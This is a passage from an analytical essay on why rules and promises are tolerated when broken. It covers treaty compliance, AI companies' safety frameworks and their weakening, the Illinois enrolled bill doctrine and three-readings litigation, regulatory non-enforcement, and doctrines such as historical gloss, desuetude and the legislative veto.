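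They also doubt that confusion or incapacity explains the most serious breaches. A Japanese cruiser, the *Atago*, was 20 per cent over its announced size under the naval treaty of the 1920s, too large an excess to result from misreading the treaty. Governments that broke trade rules to subsidise their farmers rarely claimed to have misunderstood what their partners expected.

Both sides can cite oil tankers as evidence. For more than two decades an international agreement limited how much oil ships could discharge at sea, but ships routinely discharged many times the limit. In 1978 governments began requiring tankers to carry separate ballast tanks instead, and almost all tankers complied. Downs and colleagues credit the new penalty, since a port could detain a ship that lacked the right certificate, which cost its operator about $20,000 a day. But an inspector can also spot a missing tank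 much more easily than a discharge in mid-ocean, which fits Chayes and Chayes' emphasis on openness. Because breaches became easier to see at the same time as the penalty changed, we can't tell from this case how much each contributed.

Chayes and Chayes cite the political scientist Robert Keohane, who looked through two hundred years of American foreign relations and found only forty interesting cases in which a commitment was inconvenient enough to raise a serious question about keeping it. They take this as evidence that wilful breach is rare. Downs and colleagues could reply that the United States seldom promised anything inconvenient, which seems at least as natural a reading.

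Most AI pledges are shallow by this test, since a company that promises to follow current best practice may be promising only what it would have done anyway. The Seoul promise to withhold a model is deep, so it is the kind of pledge that most needs enforcement, but it has none.

### A prediction about AI companies

Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht applied similar reasoning to AI companies in an essay of 29 July 2024, also available as a recording (The Nonlinear Library, *Corporate AI Labs' Odd Role in Their Own Governance*, 2024). They predicted that responsible scaling policies, the safety frameworks modelled on Anthropic's, "can and will easily be discarded once they become inconvenient".

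Hermle and Leicht argue that even an AI company with cautious leaders has to act as if it were maximising profit. Training the most advanced models takes enormous amounts of computing power, and the investors and technology firms that pay for it expect a return. They won't keep paying for models that the company might refuse to release on safety grounds. Hermle and Leicht cite OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in 2023 and then nearly lost most of its staff and computing power to Microsoft within hours.

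They doubted that public pressure would make up for this. Meta had not yet published a framework, and neither politicians nor customers seemed to punish it. But they thought frameworks could help the companies by easing pressure for regulation and encouraging legislators to start from the companies' own ideas.

In February 2026, nineteen months after the essay, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds. In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher treats the decision as confirming the essay's forecast. The decision does fit the forecast, and the fit is more impressive because Anthropic had the strongest reputation for safety in the industry.

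It fits the wider theory less well. If breaking a promise has almost no consequences and withdrawing it attracts attention, a company should leave the text alone and ignore it. Anthropic changed the text in public and accepted the criticism. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said it had created "enormous" pressure to declare that the company's models lacked dangerous capabilities, although he didn't believe the company had made unreasonable judgements as a result. A policy that nobody took seriously would not have created that pressure. Hermle and Leicht seem to have been right that the pledge wouldn't survive, but by then keeping it had apparently become a burden.

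### When hypocrisy becomes expensive

The main objection to this view is that a promise that puts little burden on a government or company at first may become more of a burden later. Once it has put a standard in writing, critics can quote that standard instead of arguing about what it should be.

Chayes and Chayes illustrate the effect with the missile defence treaty. Without the treaty, the Soviet Union could lawfully have built a full defence system, and the United States would have responded with a suitable military or political move. Building the same system in breach of the treaty would have damaged every area of relations between the two countries for years. They also mention the early officials of the postwar trade regime, many of whom had helped write its rules and would have found it personally embarrassing to break them.

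Gallagher's article is an example from AI. She writes for the Midas Project, a watchdog that tracks changes to companies' safety policies and breaches of them. The Midas Project could accuse xAI of releasing a model that failed xAI's own honesty threshold only because xAI had published the threshold. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for the biggest companies, but a breach can now bring a fine as well as embarrassment.

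In the made-up example, the sham was worth 8 because a scandal had only a 10 per cent chance of happening. If critics raise that chance to 50 per cent, the expected loss from a scandal rises from 1 to 5 and the sham is worth only 4. Keeping the promise is still worth 5, so the government does better to keep it. This is true whenever the chance of a scandal is above 40 per cent, even if the government is as cynical as ever.

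Defenders of this view can reasonably reply that a government or company that fears having its words quoted can choose weaker words. Gallagher reports that Anthropic complied with SB 53 through a separate and much thinner document, so the law does not cover its more detailed policy. Critics also need some freedom to speak and an audience that can act on what they say, and a North Korean who quoted the constitution to the police would have neither.

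### What each side expects to find

If promises are easy to make and break, those who make them should behave much as they would have anyway. To test this, researchers need to compare them with similar governments or companies that made no promise. Comparing their conduct before and after the promise would be misleading, because governments and companies often promise what they were already about to do. Breaches should be most common where keeping the promise is burdensome and outsiders can see little.

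Chayes and Chayes would expect breaches to fall when someone clarifies the terms or pays for the missing inspectors, even without a new penalty. The largest AI companies don't fit this explanation well, because they have plenty of money and write their own terms. Lack of capacity can still explain some failures, since OpenAI says it has no robust way to test whether a model can work autonomously over long periods. But it can't explain why a company would release a model after a test shows that it exceeds a clear limit.

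Those who think hypocrisy becomes damaging would expect a company to suffer more for the same conduct if it had promised to act otherwise. The difference should be largest where journalists, courts and political opponents are free to use the promise against the company. On this view, a company that expects no trouble can leave an inconvenient old promise in place and ignore it, but one that expects critics to quote the promise has a reason to comply or to rewrite it first.

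## The view that courts and regulators are right to hold back

Defenders of restraint think that a judge who does nothing about a known breach may be doing the job properly, because striking down a law sometimes does more harm than the breach. The judge can still look timid or even complicit.

### Why judges look away

The United States Supreme Court gave the classic argument in *Field v. Clark* in 1892. The Chicago store owner Marshall Field and other importers objected to paying duties under the Tariff Act of 1890. They argued that the act was not law because the enrolled bill, the final copy that the presiding officers of both houses sign, left out a section that Congress had passed. They wanted to use each house's journal of its proceedings as proof.

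The justices would not let the journals override the signed bill. The leaders of both houses had signed it and the president had approved it, and the justices thought courts owed an equal branch of government enough respect to accept this as proof that Congress had passed it. They thought it very unlikely that two presiding officers would conspire to present a bill Congress had never passed. They worried more that every federal statute might come to depend on how carefully clerks kept the journals.

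If judges agreed to hear such evidence, people with other motives would also sue. A company that has lost a vote on its taxes probably doesn't care how a clerk read out a bill's title, but it would sue over a missed reading if that might get rid of the tax.

Voiding a law mostly hurts people who had no part in the breach. The law at issue in the Illinois Supreme Court's *Geja's Cafe v. Metropolitan Pier & Exposition Authority* (1992) authorised $987 million in bonds to expand a Chicago convention centre, and a 1 per cent tax on restaurant meals to help repay them. If the court had struck it down over a missed reading, builders and lenders would have suffered more than legislators. A successful three-readings challenge also voids the entire act. Such a challenge to Illinois's 2023 assault weapons ban would have voided provisions on police investigations of human trafficking, which were in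 the same act.

### Valid beyond the reach of the courts

Judicial restraint does not free a legislature to ignore a constitutional rule. In *Fair Measure* (1978), the American legal scholar Lawrence Sager argued that a constitutional norm can remain fully valid even where courts do not enforce it.

Sager's main example was the federal constitution's guarantee of equal protection. When a law draws an ordinary economic distinction, judges usually uphold the law if they can think of any reasonable basis for the distinction. In *Cutinello v. Whitley* (1994), for instance, the Illinois Supreme Court upheld a law that let three fast-growing counties tax motor fuel, although an excluded neighbouring county was growing nearly as fast. The court applied the lenient test it also uses for equal protection claims. It didn't ask whether the legislature had drawn the line in the fairest place, since any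 line will leave out somebody with a good claim.

A court may uphold a law because it has worked out what equality means and found that the law satisfies it, or because judges lack the information or democratic standing to second-guess the legislature. Sager thought that lawyers often mistake the second kind of ruling for the first. The second kind decides what judges will enforce, but the norm may require more.

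On this account, legislators have a legal duty to obey the whole norm, including the part no court will enforce. They have to work out for themselves what it requires, and they can't treat a court's refusal to intervene as approval. Other bodies may also be free to do more than the courts. For example, Sager thought Congress could use its power to enforce equal protection against practices that judges would leave alone.

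Few people think the justices of the United States Supreme Court have no legal duty to follow the constitution, even though no higher court can make them follow it. This example answers the objection that a duty with no remedy is a duty in name only. A more practical worry comes from Schauer's argument that officials who believe in a policy easily persuade themselves that the constitution allows it. Sager may be right about what legislators have a duty to do, but his argument gives them no new reason to do it.

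### Regulators and the choice of cases

Regulators also have the excuse that they can't pursue everyone. The leading American case is *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985). Prisoners sentenced to death by lethal injection in Texas and Oklahoma asked the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to intervene because it had never approved the drugs for executions. The FDA declined, and the prisoners sued to make it act.

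The Supreme Court ruled for the agency, holding that courts should normally presume they can't review an agency's decision not to enforce the law. To make that decision, the agency must judge whether a breach has occurred, whether it would win the case, and whether the money would do more good elsewhere. An agency knows more about these things than a judge does. The court added that an agency that declines to act usually isn't using its power to coerce anyone, so judges have less reason to step in.

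The presumption has limits. Congress can tell an agency when it must act, and courts can then enforce those instructions. The justices also left open whether courts could intervene if an agency adopted a general policy of non-enforcement so extreme that it amounted to abandoning its duties. An agency that passes over one breach can still prosecute the next, but a general policy of non-enforcement leads everyone to conclude that the rule no longer matters.

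An agency that doesn't want to prosecute can also issue a warning. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite recommended that regulators start with persuasion and move on to warnings, then fines, and finally measures such as revoking a firm's licence. Many firms break rules through ignorance or carelessness and will stop when told to. Punishing them at once may teach them to hide problems and fight inspectors. But Ayres and Braithwaite thought persuasion worked best when firms knew the regulator could and would go further.

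Suppose 100 firms are breaking a rule, and a warning costs the regulator 1 while a lawsuit costs 20. Suing all of them would cost 2,000. If the regulator warns all 100, 60 comply, and it sues the other 40, it spends 100 + 40 × 20 = 900. Warnings save money as long as more than 5 firms comply. But if the regulator never sues the firms that ignore its warnings, others will notice, and the next warning may persuade hardly anyone.

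The Federal Trade Commission has much the same freedom in enforcing AI companies' safety promises. It could reasonably warn a company whose published framework is unclear before suing it, and it could also decide that its lawyers should work on an ordinary fraud instead. Neither choice would mean it had approved the company's conduct.

### How Illinois empties and refills a bill

Illinois is a more thorough test of the case for restraint than most places, because its judges have complained for more than thirty years about a breach they decline to remedy.

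The Illinois constitution (FindLaw, *Constitution of the State of Illinois Art. IV, § 8*) requires each house to read every bill "by title" on three separate days. Members must receive copies of the bill and every amendment before the final vote. The speaker of the House and the president of the Senate then sign the bill "to certify that the procedural requirements for passage have been met".

Forty-seven legislators who sued in 2025 said in their complaint that the readings are meant to give members time to understand and debate what they are voting on, and to give the public a chance to comment (Illinois Senate GOP, *Three Readings Complaint File Stamped*, 2025).

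Legislative leaders can avoid the delay by using a bill that has already been through most of its readings. Miller (2025), in *Two more Republican-filed Enrolled Bill Doctrine lawsuits fail*, describes the usual method. One chamber reads the title of a bill on three days and passes it. The second chamber moves it to third reading, and then a member offers an amendment that replaces its contents with an unrelated law. The second chamber passes the new version and sends it back to the first, which only has to agree to the amendment. Both chambers can vote on the same day without a committee hearing.

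The assault weapons ban began as House Bill 5471, a proposal of about ten pages on insurance. Its title, "an Act concerning regulation", could cover almost anything. Justice Lisa Holder White traced the bill's progress in a dissent in *Caulkins v. Pritzker* (2023), which State Court Report reproduces.

| Date | Stage | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| 28 January 2022 | A member introduces the bill in the House | Insurance |
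| 1 and 4 March 2022 | The House holds the second and third readings and passes the bill 104–0, in a batch with 43 others | Insurance |
| 7 March and 30 November 2022 | The Senate holds the first and second readings | Insurance |
| 8 and 9 January 2023 | The Senate replaces the contents, holds the third reading and passes the bill 34–20 | Assault weapons |
| 10 January 2023 | The House agrees to the changes 68–41, both leaders certify the bill and the governor signs it | Assault weapons |

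Holder White dates the replacement to a 110-page amendment that the Senate president filed on 8 January. Miller (2023), in *Question of the day*, places the ban in an amendment from 9 January and estimates that the measure passed both chambers in about 24 hours. On either account, the House had the weapons ban before it for one day.

The leaders' signatures then blocked any challenge to the procedure. Illinois courts apply the enrolled bill doctrine even if the legislature's own website shows that a bill broke the rules.

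### From journals to signatures

For more than a century Illinois had one of the country's stricter rules. In 1853 its Supreme Court held that the legislature's journals could prove that a bill had never become law, and that if the journals didn't record a required step, courts should presume the legislature hadn't taken it. In the 1860s the court struck down the act that paid the state government's ordinary expenses because the House journal didn't show that anyone had read the bill or voted on it.

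The court kept enforcing this rule in the twentieth century. It let a taxpayer challenge funding for the University of Illinois under a 1911 act because the journals did not show that members had received printed copies of the last-minute amendments. Other courts had said that legislative journals were too badly kept to use as evidence, but the Illinois judges saw no reason to be lenient about an elected legislature's record-keeping.

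The delegates who wrote a new state constitution in 1970 wanted to end these lawsuits. The convention's committee on the legislature complained that the journal rule led to "complex litigation over procedures and technicalities". It proposed that the presiding officers' signatures become conclusive proof, and the convention adopted the certification clause.

The committee's explanation is the best evidence for the doctrine, but the constitution doesn't use the word "conclusive". In a 1995 dissent that Holder White later quoted, Justice James Heiple pointed out that voters had ratified the text, not the delegates' debates. He thought no voter could have guessed from the text that two signatures would override the other requirements. In Heiple's view, the signatures create a presumption that the legislature followed the rules, and evidence can rebut it. If the signatures were conclusive, he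 warned, the two leaders could turn a bill into law without either house voting on it, as long as the governor didn't veto it.

The majority in 1995 replied that the convention had deliberately left the question of readings to the presiding officers, which is a fair account of what the committee intended. It also means that the leaders who scheduled the votes, and who usually want the bill to pass, decide whether it has met the rules.

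### Warnings from 1992 to 2026

The restaurant owners who challenged the convention-centre tax in 1992 had unusually good evidence, because the public authority that collected the tax did not dispute the breach. Both sides agreed that ignoring the three-readings requirement had become "a procedural regularity".

The Illinois Supreme Court still upheld the tax. It relied on the convention's decision and on the separation of powers, which it found more compelling "for today at least". But it observed that the convention had expected breaches to be rare. One delegate had assured the others that if anyone tried fraud or chicanery, "the legislature would certainly take care of them". The justices found that the legislature had instead shown "remarkably poor self-discipline in policing itself". They reserved the right to reconsider if this continued.

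Two years later, in *Cutinello*, opponents of the fuel tax asked the court to reconsider. The court declined, saying it still found its earlier reasons persuasive.

The next big case, *Friends of the Parks v. Chicago Park District* (2003), concerned the renovation of Soldier Field, the Chicago Bears' football stadium, for which the legislature had authorised $399 million in bonds. The plaintiffs alleged that the legislature had shown the same poor self-discipline as before. The Illinois Supreme Court thought the record too thin to show whether this was true, and the leaders had in any case certified the bill. The court urged the legislature to follow the rule and described its own duty to secure obedience to the constitution as "an equally important concern".

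Holder White and Justice David Overstreet wanted to act on the warnings in *Caulkins*, but the majority did not decide the question. The trial court had struck down the weapons ban on other grounds and rejected the three-readings claim. When the state appealed, the gun owners who had brought the case raised that claim again in response. The majority held that the owners should have filed their own appeal, known as a cross-appeal, because the claim would have voided the whole act and the trial court had voided only part of it.

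Holder White answered that an appeal court may uphold a judgment for any reason in the record, and that both sides had argued the point. She would have held that the signatures created a presumption, which the legislature's own website rebutted. If the court struck down the act, she wrote, the legislature would need only three days in each house to pass it properly.

Lower courts have to follow the Supreme Court, so their judges could only object. Holder White quoted *Accuracy Firearms v. Pritzker*, another 2023 case about the weapons ban, in which appellate judges said that people now took the unheeded warnings as a sign of judicial acceptance. The judges also thought the doctrine diminished the oath legislators take to support the constitution.

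In July 2023 another panel of the Illinois Appellate Court decided *First Midwest Bank v. Rossi*, which concerned a law on interest in injury cases. According to the National Law Review's *Illinois Prejudgment Interest Update*, the panel found that the legislature had broken the three-readings rule but upheld the law because precedent required it to. It called on the state Supreme Court to reject the enrolled bill doctrine. Eye On Illinois' *Top court again urged to revisit enrolled bill doctrine precedent* describes a similar protest by Justice Mark Boie in May 2025, in another case about the weapons ban.

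In *Piasa Armory, LLC v. Raoul* (2025), a gun dealer challenged an Illinois law that sends most constitutional lawsuits against the state to courts in two counties. The dealer also filed a cross-appeal on the readings rule, which the Illinois Supreme Court dismissed for lack of jurisdiction. Justice Overstreet wrote that he would no longer make trial judges ignore breaches of the rule. Justice Holder White stood by her earlier dissent but didn't apply it, because this time the state had not had a chance to argue the question.

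The 47 legislators, all from the Republican minority, brought the most direct challenge, against Senate Bill 328. The bill began as a measure on court paperwork. On 31 May 2025, in the last hours of the session, a House amendment replaced its contents with rules that made it easier to sue out-of-state companies in Illinois over toxic substances. Both chambers had passed the bill by the next day.

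A trial judge dismissed the suit, and the Illinois Appellate Court upheld the dismissal on 11 August 2026 in *McCombie v. Welch* (2026). The three appellate judges held that they could not strike down the law even if the legislature had broken the rule, and they did not decide whether it had. They regretted being "constitutionally required to turn a blind eye" to possible violations. No report of a further appeal had appeared by early December 2026, though the legislators may have asked the Supreme Court to hear one.

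Miller, who has followed these suits for years, thought they were meant to reach the Supreme Court eventually but doubted its 5–2 Democratic majority would side with the Republicans. The partisan split makes it harder to know how much of the courts' restraint comes from principle. It also lends some support to the fear that procedural suits give whoever lost the vote a second chance. *Republicans sue again over Three Readings Rule (Updated)* (Miller, 2025) reports that in June 2025 Republican leaders attacked Senate Bill 328 as harmful to jobs in the same statement that announced their suit.

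### Is reading the title enough?

The state has also argued that there was no breach. The constitution requires a bill to be read "by title", and the title of House Bill 5471 did not have to change when its contents did. In its *Caulkins* brief, quoted in Capitol Fax's *Another view* (2023), the state rejected the idea that anyone had to read out the text. It conceded that some cases had required three readings for substantial amendments, but those cases relied on a 1950 decision that interpreted the previous constitution. The legislative leaders made a similar argument in 2025.

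The argument is stronger than its critics admit. Earlier constitutions required the clerk to read the entire bill aloud, apparently because many legislators couldn't read, but the 1970 text requires reading only the title. Its next sentence covers amendments and requires that members receive copies before the final vote. The drafters could have also required new readings after an amendment, but they did not.

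Courts would also have to decide how large an amendment must be to restart the three days, a question a reader of Miller's site raised in 2023. Legislators often amend bills late because they are still negotiating. Correcting a date presumably shouldn't restart the count, and replacing a bill's insurance provisions with provisions on assault weapons presumably should, but courts would have to rule on everything in between. The 1970 convention had hoped to spare them that kind of work.

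But the literal interpretation leaves the rule with almost no purpose. Nobody who hears "an Act concerning regulation" on three days would learn that a weapons ban is coming. Holder White called it an affront to the public to count readings of a completely different bill. Her objection is strongest when an amendment replaces the whole text, because then only the number and title remain from the bill that members heard about.

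If the state is right about titles, many of the supposed breaches were lawful, and the court was wrong to criticize the legislature for them. Defenders of restraint would get the result they want, but their argument would not apply to those cases because it assumes there was a breach to tolerate.

### Do the warnings help the case for restraint?

Under Sager's theory, the warnings are useful. In 1992 the court upheld the tax but called the missing readings a "constitutional violation", so no legislator could honestly claim that the court had approved of the practice. A minority leader or governor can still quote the court to insist on three readings. If the judges had upheld the tax without comment, the rule would have been easier to forget.

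The warnings seem not to have changed the legislature's behaviour. In 1992 the court threatened to reconsider if the breaches continued, and appellate judges were still finding breaches in 2023. Ayres and Braithwaite would expect warnings to fail when the enforcer never goes beyond them. Legislative leaders had seen the court decline to act in 1994 and 2003, so they had little reason to expect anything different when they rushed the weapons ban through.

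The warnings also fit badly with the court's main legal argument. If the constitution makes the signatures conclusive, they are conclusive however often the legislature breaks the rule, and the court had no grounds for threatening to change its mind. If the court is free to change its mind, the doctrine is at least partly its own policy, and the court needs to explain why that policy still makes sense when the legislature doesn't police itself as the convention expected. The court repeated its reasons in 1994 and 2003 without explaining this.

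Some of the other reasons for restraint have weakened. Judges no longer need to rely on a clerk's handwriting, since the General Assembly posts the history of each bill online, and in 1992 nobody disputed the facts. Respect for an equal branch is still a reason for restraint, but the court has struck down laws under the single-subject rule, which is in the same section of the constitution.

The harm of voiding laws is a better reason to hold back, and that harm grows each year the court tolerates breaches. Another reader of Miller's site guessed that half or more of the laws passed since 1970 might be voided if the court enforced the rule. Voiding even a tenth of them would cause chaos. The court could avoid most of this by enforcing the rule only for bills passed after a date announced in advance. Legislators would have fair warning, and complying would take them a few days per bill. The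 court did something similar in 1959, when it ended school districts' immunity from injury suits for future cases and for the injured child who had sued.

The court had a reasonable case for holding back in 1992, when it could still hope that a public rebuke would work. Its best remaining argument is that the drafters of the 1970 constitution chose to trust the presiding officers, and that voters can amend the constitution if they regret that choice. That argument doesn't depend on whether the legislature behaves well, though the court's warnings make it less convincing.

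Despite the warnings, the legislature's lawyers have also become bolder. In 1992, the public authority defending the restaurant tax accepted that the legislature had broken the rule. By 2025, the speaker of the House and the president of the Senate were arguing that a bill given new contents on the last night of the session had complied with it.

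## The view that long practice changes the rule

The legislative leaders in Illinois defended themselves with the wording of the constitution. They could have argued more boldly that legislators have passed bills this way so openly and for so long that the practice no longer breaks the rule. On this view, people who complain about tolerated breach are often quoting a rule that has changed its meaning or lapsed.

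The best argument for the view starts with the difficulty of keeping a constitution up to date. Its drafters could not foresee every situation, and amending the text may take a majority that nobody can assemble, so officials have to act in the meantime. If they act openly, and those who could stop them go along through several changes of party, the arrangement has probably worked tolerably well, and other people will have come to rely on it. A judge who declared a century of appointments unlawful would cast doubt on every decision the appointees made, for the sake of a reading that nobody in government had followed in living memory.

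Fairness also supports this view, because someone who does what everyone in the same position has always done, in plain view of the authorities, has good reason to think it lawful.

### Appointments while the Senate is away

The American constitution requires the Senate's consent for senior federal appointments, but the president alone may fill vacancies that "may happen during the Recess of the Senate". Such appointments last until the end of the Senate's next session. In January 2012 Barack Obama used this clause to appoint three members of the National Labor Relations Board, which rules on disputes between employers and unions. The Senate was meeting briefly every Tuesday and Friday, with no business planned, and Obama made the appointments between two of these meetings. A Pepsi-Cola distributor that had lost a case before the board objected that three of its five members held office unlawfully.

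The Supreme Court first interpreted the Recess Appointments Clause in *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), more than two hundred years after ratification. Justice Stephen Breyer, writing for a majority of five, put "significant weight" on the past practice of presidents and senators. He cited James Madison, who had expected practice to settle the meaning of some of the constitution's terms. He also relied on a 1929 case in which the court had quoted a rule of thumb that an executive practice of at least twenty years, in which the legislature has acquiesced, deserves great regard when the text is doubtful.

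| What presidents had done | Record | Senate's response | Court's decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made appointments during long breaks within a session, as well as between sessions | In all four years before the Depression that had such breaks, and thousands of times in total, counting military posts | No formal objection | Lawful |
| Filled posts that were already vacant when the recess began | Every president since James Buchanan | Objected in 1863, relented by 1940 | Lawful |
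| Made appointments in recesses shorter than ten days | A few, all between sessions | A committee objected to the most blatant case | Presumed unlawful |
| Treated very brief sessions as part of a longer recess | Obama in 2012 | Recorded itself as in session | Unlawful |

History mattered most for posts that were already vacant when the recess began. Breyer conceded that a vacancy most naturally "happens" when someone leaves the post. He preferred Attorney General William Wirt's 1823 reading, which covers any vacancy that happens to exist during the recess. Wirt imagined an official in a distant part of the country leaving on the last day of the Senate's session. On the narrower reading, the president could not fill the post until the senators came back, however badly the public needed it filled.

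On short recesses, the same kind of evidence counted against the president. Breyer found no appointment made during a break of less than ten days within a session. He knew of a few breaks that short between sessions in which presidents had made appointments. Harry Truman made one in a three-day recess, and Theodore Roosevelt made more than 160 in 1903, in the instant between the end of one session and the start of the next. Breyer called these "anomalies". He evidently thought they were too few to create a power, but he didn't say how many would have been enough.

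Obama's theory about the brief sessions failed for a different reason. The Senate had said it was in session, its rules allowed it to do business, and it had passed a bill at one of the meetings. Breyer deferred to the Senate's own account, citing *Field v. Clark*, the case behind the enrolled bill doctrine. Obama had therefore acted during a three-day break. All nine justices agreed that his appointments were invalid, but future presidents kept most of the power their predecessors had claimed.

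### Gaining power by trespass

Justice Antonin Scalia, joined by three colleagues, agreed with the result but attacked almost all of the majority's reasoning. He accused it of adopting an "adverse-possession theory of executive authority". Under adverse possession, a rule of property law, someone who openly occupies another person's land for enough years becomes its owner if the original owner never sues.

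Scalia accepted that practice should guide the reading of an ambiguous provision if it had been open, widespread and unchallenged since the early days of the republic. He thought the clause was clear and the practice met none of these conditions. The government's lawyers had found only ten appointments to already-vacant posts between 1823 and 1863, mostly to minor offices such as deputy postmaster of Janesville, Wisconsin. The Senate noticed when Abraham Lincoln put David Davis on the Supreme Court this way in 1862. Within months a committee had denounced Wirt's reading as a "perversion of language", and Congress had passed a law denying such appointees their pay.

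Breyer discounted that law, partly because senators could have gone further and made it a crime to accept such a post. That standard is too demanding, since a legislature that withholds people's salaries for nearly eighty years has surely objected. In 1940 Congress let many of these appointees collect their pay, which Breyer read as acceptance and Scalia as reluctance to punish individuals for a dispute that wasn't theirs. Breyer had better evidence in a 1916 vote, when the Senate chose to pay one such appointee and speakers on both sides agreed that the president had the power to make the appointment. His argument is also stronger for appointments made during breaks in the middle of a session, because Scalia could point to no formal Senate objection to them.

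### Rules that fall out of use

Historical gloss leaves a rule in force with a new or clearer meaning. A rule might also lapse through lack of use, which lawyers call desuetude. In *Los métodos de la reforma informal*, the constitutional scholar Richard Albert treats desuetude as a way of amending a constitution informally, and sets demanding conditions for it. A provision stops binding later political actors only if their predecessors consciously left it unused for a sustained period and publicly repudiated it.

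These conditions exclude rules that people have merely forgotten or had no occasion to use. English judges went further and refused to let even a very old procedure lapse. In 1818 the Court of King's Bench held that a man accused of murder could still demand trial by combat, which Parliament quickly abolished. Scottish law recognises desuetude, but it also requires more than disuse.

Canada has one of the best candidates for a rule changed by long disuse. Its constitution still allows the federal government to cancel a provincial law within a year of receiving it. Federal governments used this power 112 times, most recently in 1943, and have since declined to use it even against laws they strongly opposed. In 1992 federal and provincial leaders agreed to abolish it as part of a package of constitutional amendments, but voters rejected the package. This history looks like conscious disuse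 and public repudiation. But the agreement to abolish the power also suggests that the leaders thought it still existed, and in 1981 Canada's Supreme Court had described it as disused but still open in law.

*Constitutional Disuse or Desuetude* (Albert, 2014) examines the harder case of Article V, which governs amendments to the American constitution. No amendment has been completed since 1992, but members of Congress keep proposing them, so they have hardly repudiated the process.

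The Canadian case is easier than most because it concerns a power, and a government that never cancels a provincial law breaks no rule. A legislature that stops performing a duty breaks the rule each time, so letting duties lapse in the same way would reward the people who ignored them. Albert's requirement of public repudiation would usually prevent this, since officials who ignore a duty seldom say that it no longer binds them. Legislators in Illinois, for example, still read out titles on three days, as their constitution requires, and still swear to uphold it.

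### When a regulator stays silent for decades

Regulators' silence can also protect the people they regulate. Drug companies employ "detailers" to visit doctors and encourage them to prescribe particular drugs. Federal law generally entitles employees to overtime pay but exempts "outside salesmen". The companies had treated detailers as salesmen for decades, although a detailer can get only a non-binding promise to prescribe from a doctor. Two detailers sued their employer, GlaxoSmithKline, for overtime, and the Department of Labor supported them with a new interpretation of its own regulations.

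Courts at that time usually deferred to an agency's reading of its own ambiguous rules, but in *Christopher v. SmithKline Beecham Corp* (2012) the Supreme Court refused to defer to the Labor Department. The law firm Gibson Dunn (2012) highlighted the Court's observation that the department had never brought an enforcement action over drug companies' practice of not paying their sales representatives overtime, or otherwise suggested that it was unlawful. The majority acknowledged that agencies have many reasons for not enforcing a rule, citing *Heckler v. Chaney*. But it reasoned that after such "conspicuous inaction", a company might face huge liability for conduct it had no reason to think unlawful.

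An agency may therefore be free to stay silent and still be worse off for it later. In this case, the court refused to defer to the department because of its silence, but that silence did not settle whether detailers were salesmen. The justices decided that question themselves, and *U.S. Supreme Court Holds Pharmaceutical Sales Representatives Are Exempt Outside Sales Employees* (Schreter, Black and Henninger, 2012) reports that they split 5–4. Had one justice in the majority read the exemption differently, the company could have lost despite the department's years of inaction. Surprise is also mainly an objection to penalties for past conduct, and an agency can avoid it by giving clear notice before it starts to enforce.

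### The veto that survived its own abolition

Presidents and Congress had used the legislative veto for fifty years when the Supreme Court struck it down. Some laws allowed the one-house veto that Schauer thought efficient, while others let both houses together, or even a single committee, cancel an executive decision without passing a new law. Fisher (1993), in *The Legislative Veto*, traces the device to Herbert Hoover, who wanted to reorganise the government without having to get every change passed by Congress. A 1932 law let him do so unless either house objected within sixty days. Presidents gained authority that Congress would not otherwise have given them, and Congress kept a quick way to stop them from misusing it.

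Jagdish Rai Chadha came to the United States on a student visa and stayed after it expired. An immigration judge suspended his deportation, finding that he was of good character and would suffer extreme hardship if he had to leave. The House of Representatives then vetoed his suspension and five others from a list of 340.

The Supreme Court ruled for Chadha in *INS v. Chadha* (1983). Chief Justice Warren Burger held that Congress must follow the full procedure for making a law whenever it changes the legal rights of people outside Congress. Burger thought the veto's usefulness was no defence, and wrote that its growing popularity had "sharpened rather than blunted" the court's scrutiny. Thirty-one years later, Breyer wrote nearly the opposite about recess appointments.

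The two cases can be partly reconciled. The constitution sets out fairly precisely how a bill becomes law, whereas "the recess" can reasonably mean more than one kind of break. Presidents had also been inconsistent in accepting the legislative veto. In January 1933, days after the House used it to reject all of Hoover's reorganisation plans, his attorney general questioned whether it was constitutional. In 1978 Jimmy Carter declared every legislative veto unconstitutional, but on the same day his attorney general told reporters that the administration might still abide by one over arms sales, out of "comity" between the branches.

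Congress responded to *Chadha* by removing vetoes from several laws and adding them to many more. Fisher counted more than 200 new ones by October 1992 and put the number above 400 in *Legislative Vetoes After Chadha* (2005), a Congressional Research Service report. The Service's *Statutory Mechanisms for Agency Oversight After INS v. Chadha* (2026) cites another survey that found nearly 1,000 by the end of 2013, though the counts may not use the same method. Congress has largely given up vetoes by a whole house. Most of the new ones require an agency to get a committee's approval, usually before moving money around.

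Presidents often sign these bills while announcing that they will treat the vetoes as having no legal force, but their agencies tend to comply anyway. In 1984, after Ronald Reagan objected to several committee vetoes, the House Appropriations Committee offered to remove the one that applied to NASA, along with NASA's permission to exceed the spending limits on its programmes. NASA would then have needed a new law each time it wanted to exceed a limit. NASA's head, James Beggs, proposed instead that Congress move the limits into an explanatory document with no legal force, and that NASA promise not to exceed them without the committees' approval. Fisher found NASA still keeping this promise nine years later, because the committees could put the limits back into law if it didn't.

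Agencies and committees found an arrangement that suited them and kept it after the country's highest court had forbidden its formal version. Presidents do not accept that this practice has changed what the constitution means, and they keep denying that committee vetoes bind anyone. The agencies' compliance is poor evidence of what they think the law allows, because it is prudent for an agency to obey the committee that sets its budget.

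The political scientist Joseph Postell (2026) argues that the Supreme Court should reverse *Chadha* unless it is willing to limit how much discretion Congress can give to agencies. His argument depends on consistency between the court's doctrines, so it would be equally strong if Congress had stopped writing legislative vetoes after the ruling.

### Whose acceptance counts

A practice that changes a rule usually has to begin with somebody breaking or at least stretching the rule. The first president to fill an old vacancy during a recess had no earlier practice to rely on. A politician who understands this can deliberately repeat a breach until successors treat it as normal, and so change a constitution without the votes an amendment needs. If repetition alone were enough to change a rule, the people who broke it most often would have the strongest defence for doing so.

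The acceptance therefore has to come from someone else. In property law, an owner who fails to sue loses only their own land. Scalia objected that the Senate's role in appointments exists to protect the public, so senators can't give it away by neglect. Applied strictly, this objection would stop practice from ever settling a dispute between branches of government, and Scalia himself was willing to count some early practices. A more moderate version would require acceptance by a body that loses power under the practice and could have resisted it. The Senate roughly meets that requirement. In *Chadha*, by contrast, Congress and successive presidents had traded powers, and the man facing deportation had no part in the trade.

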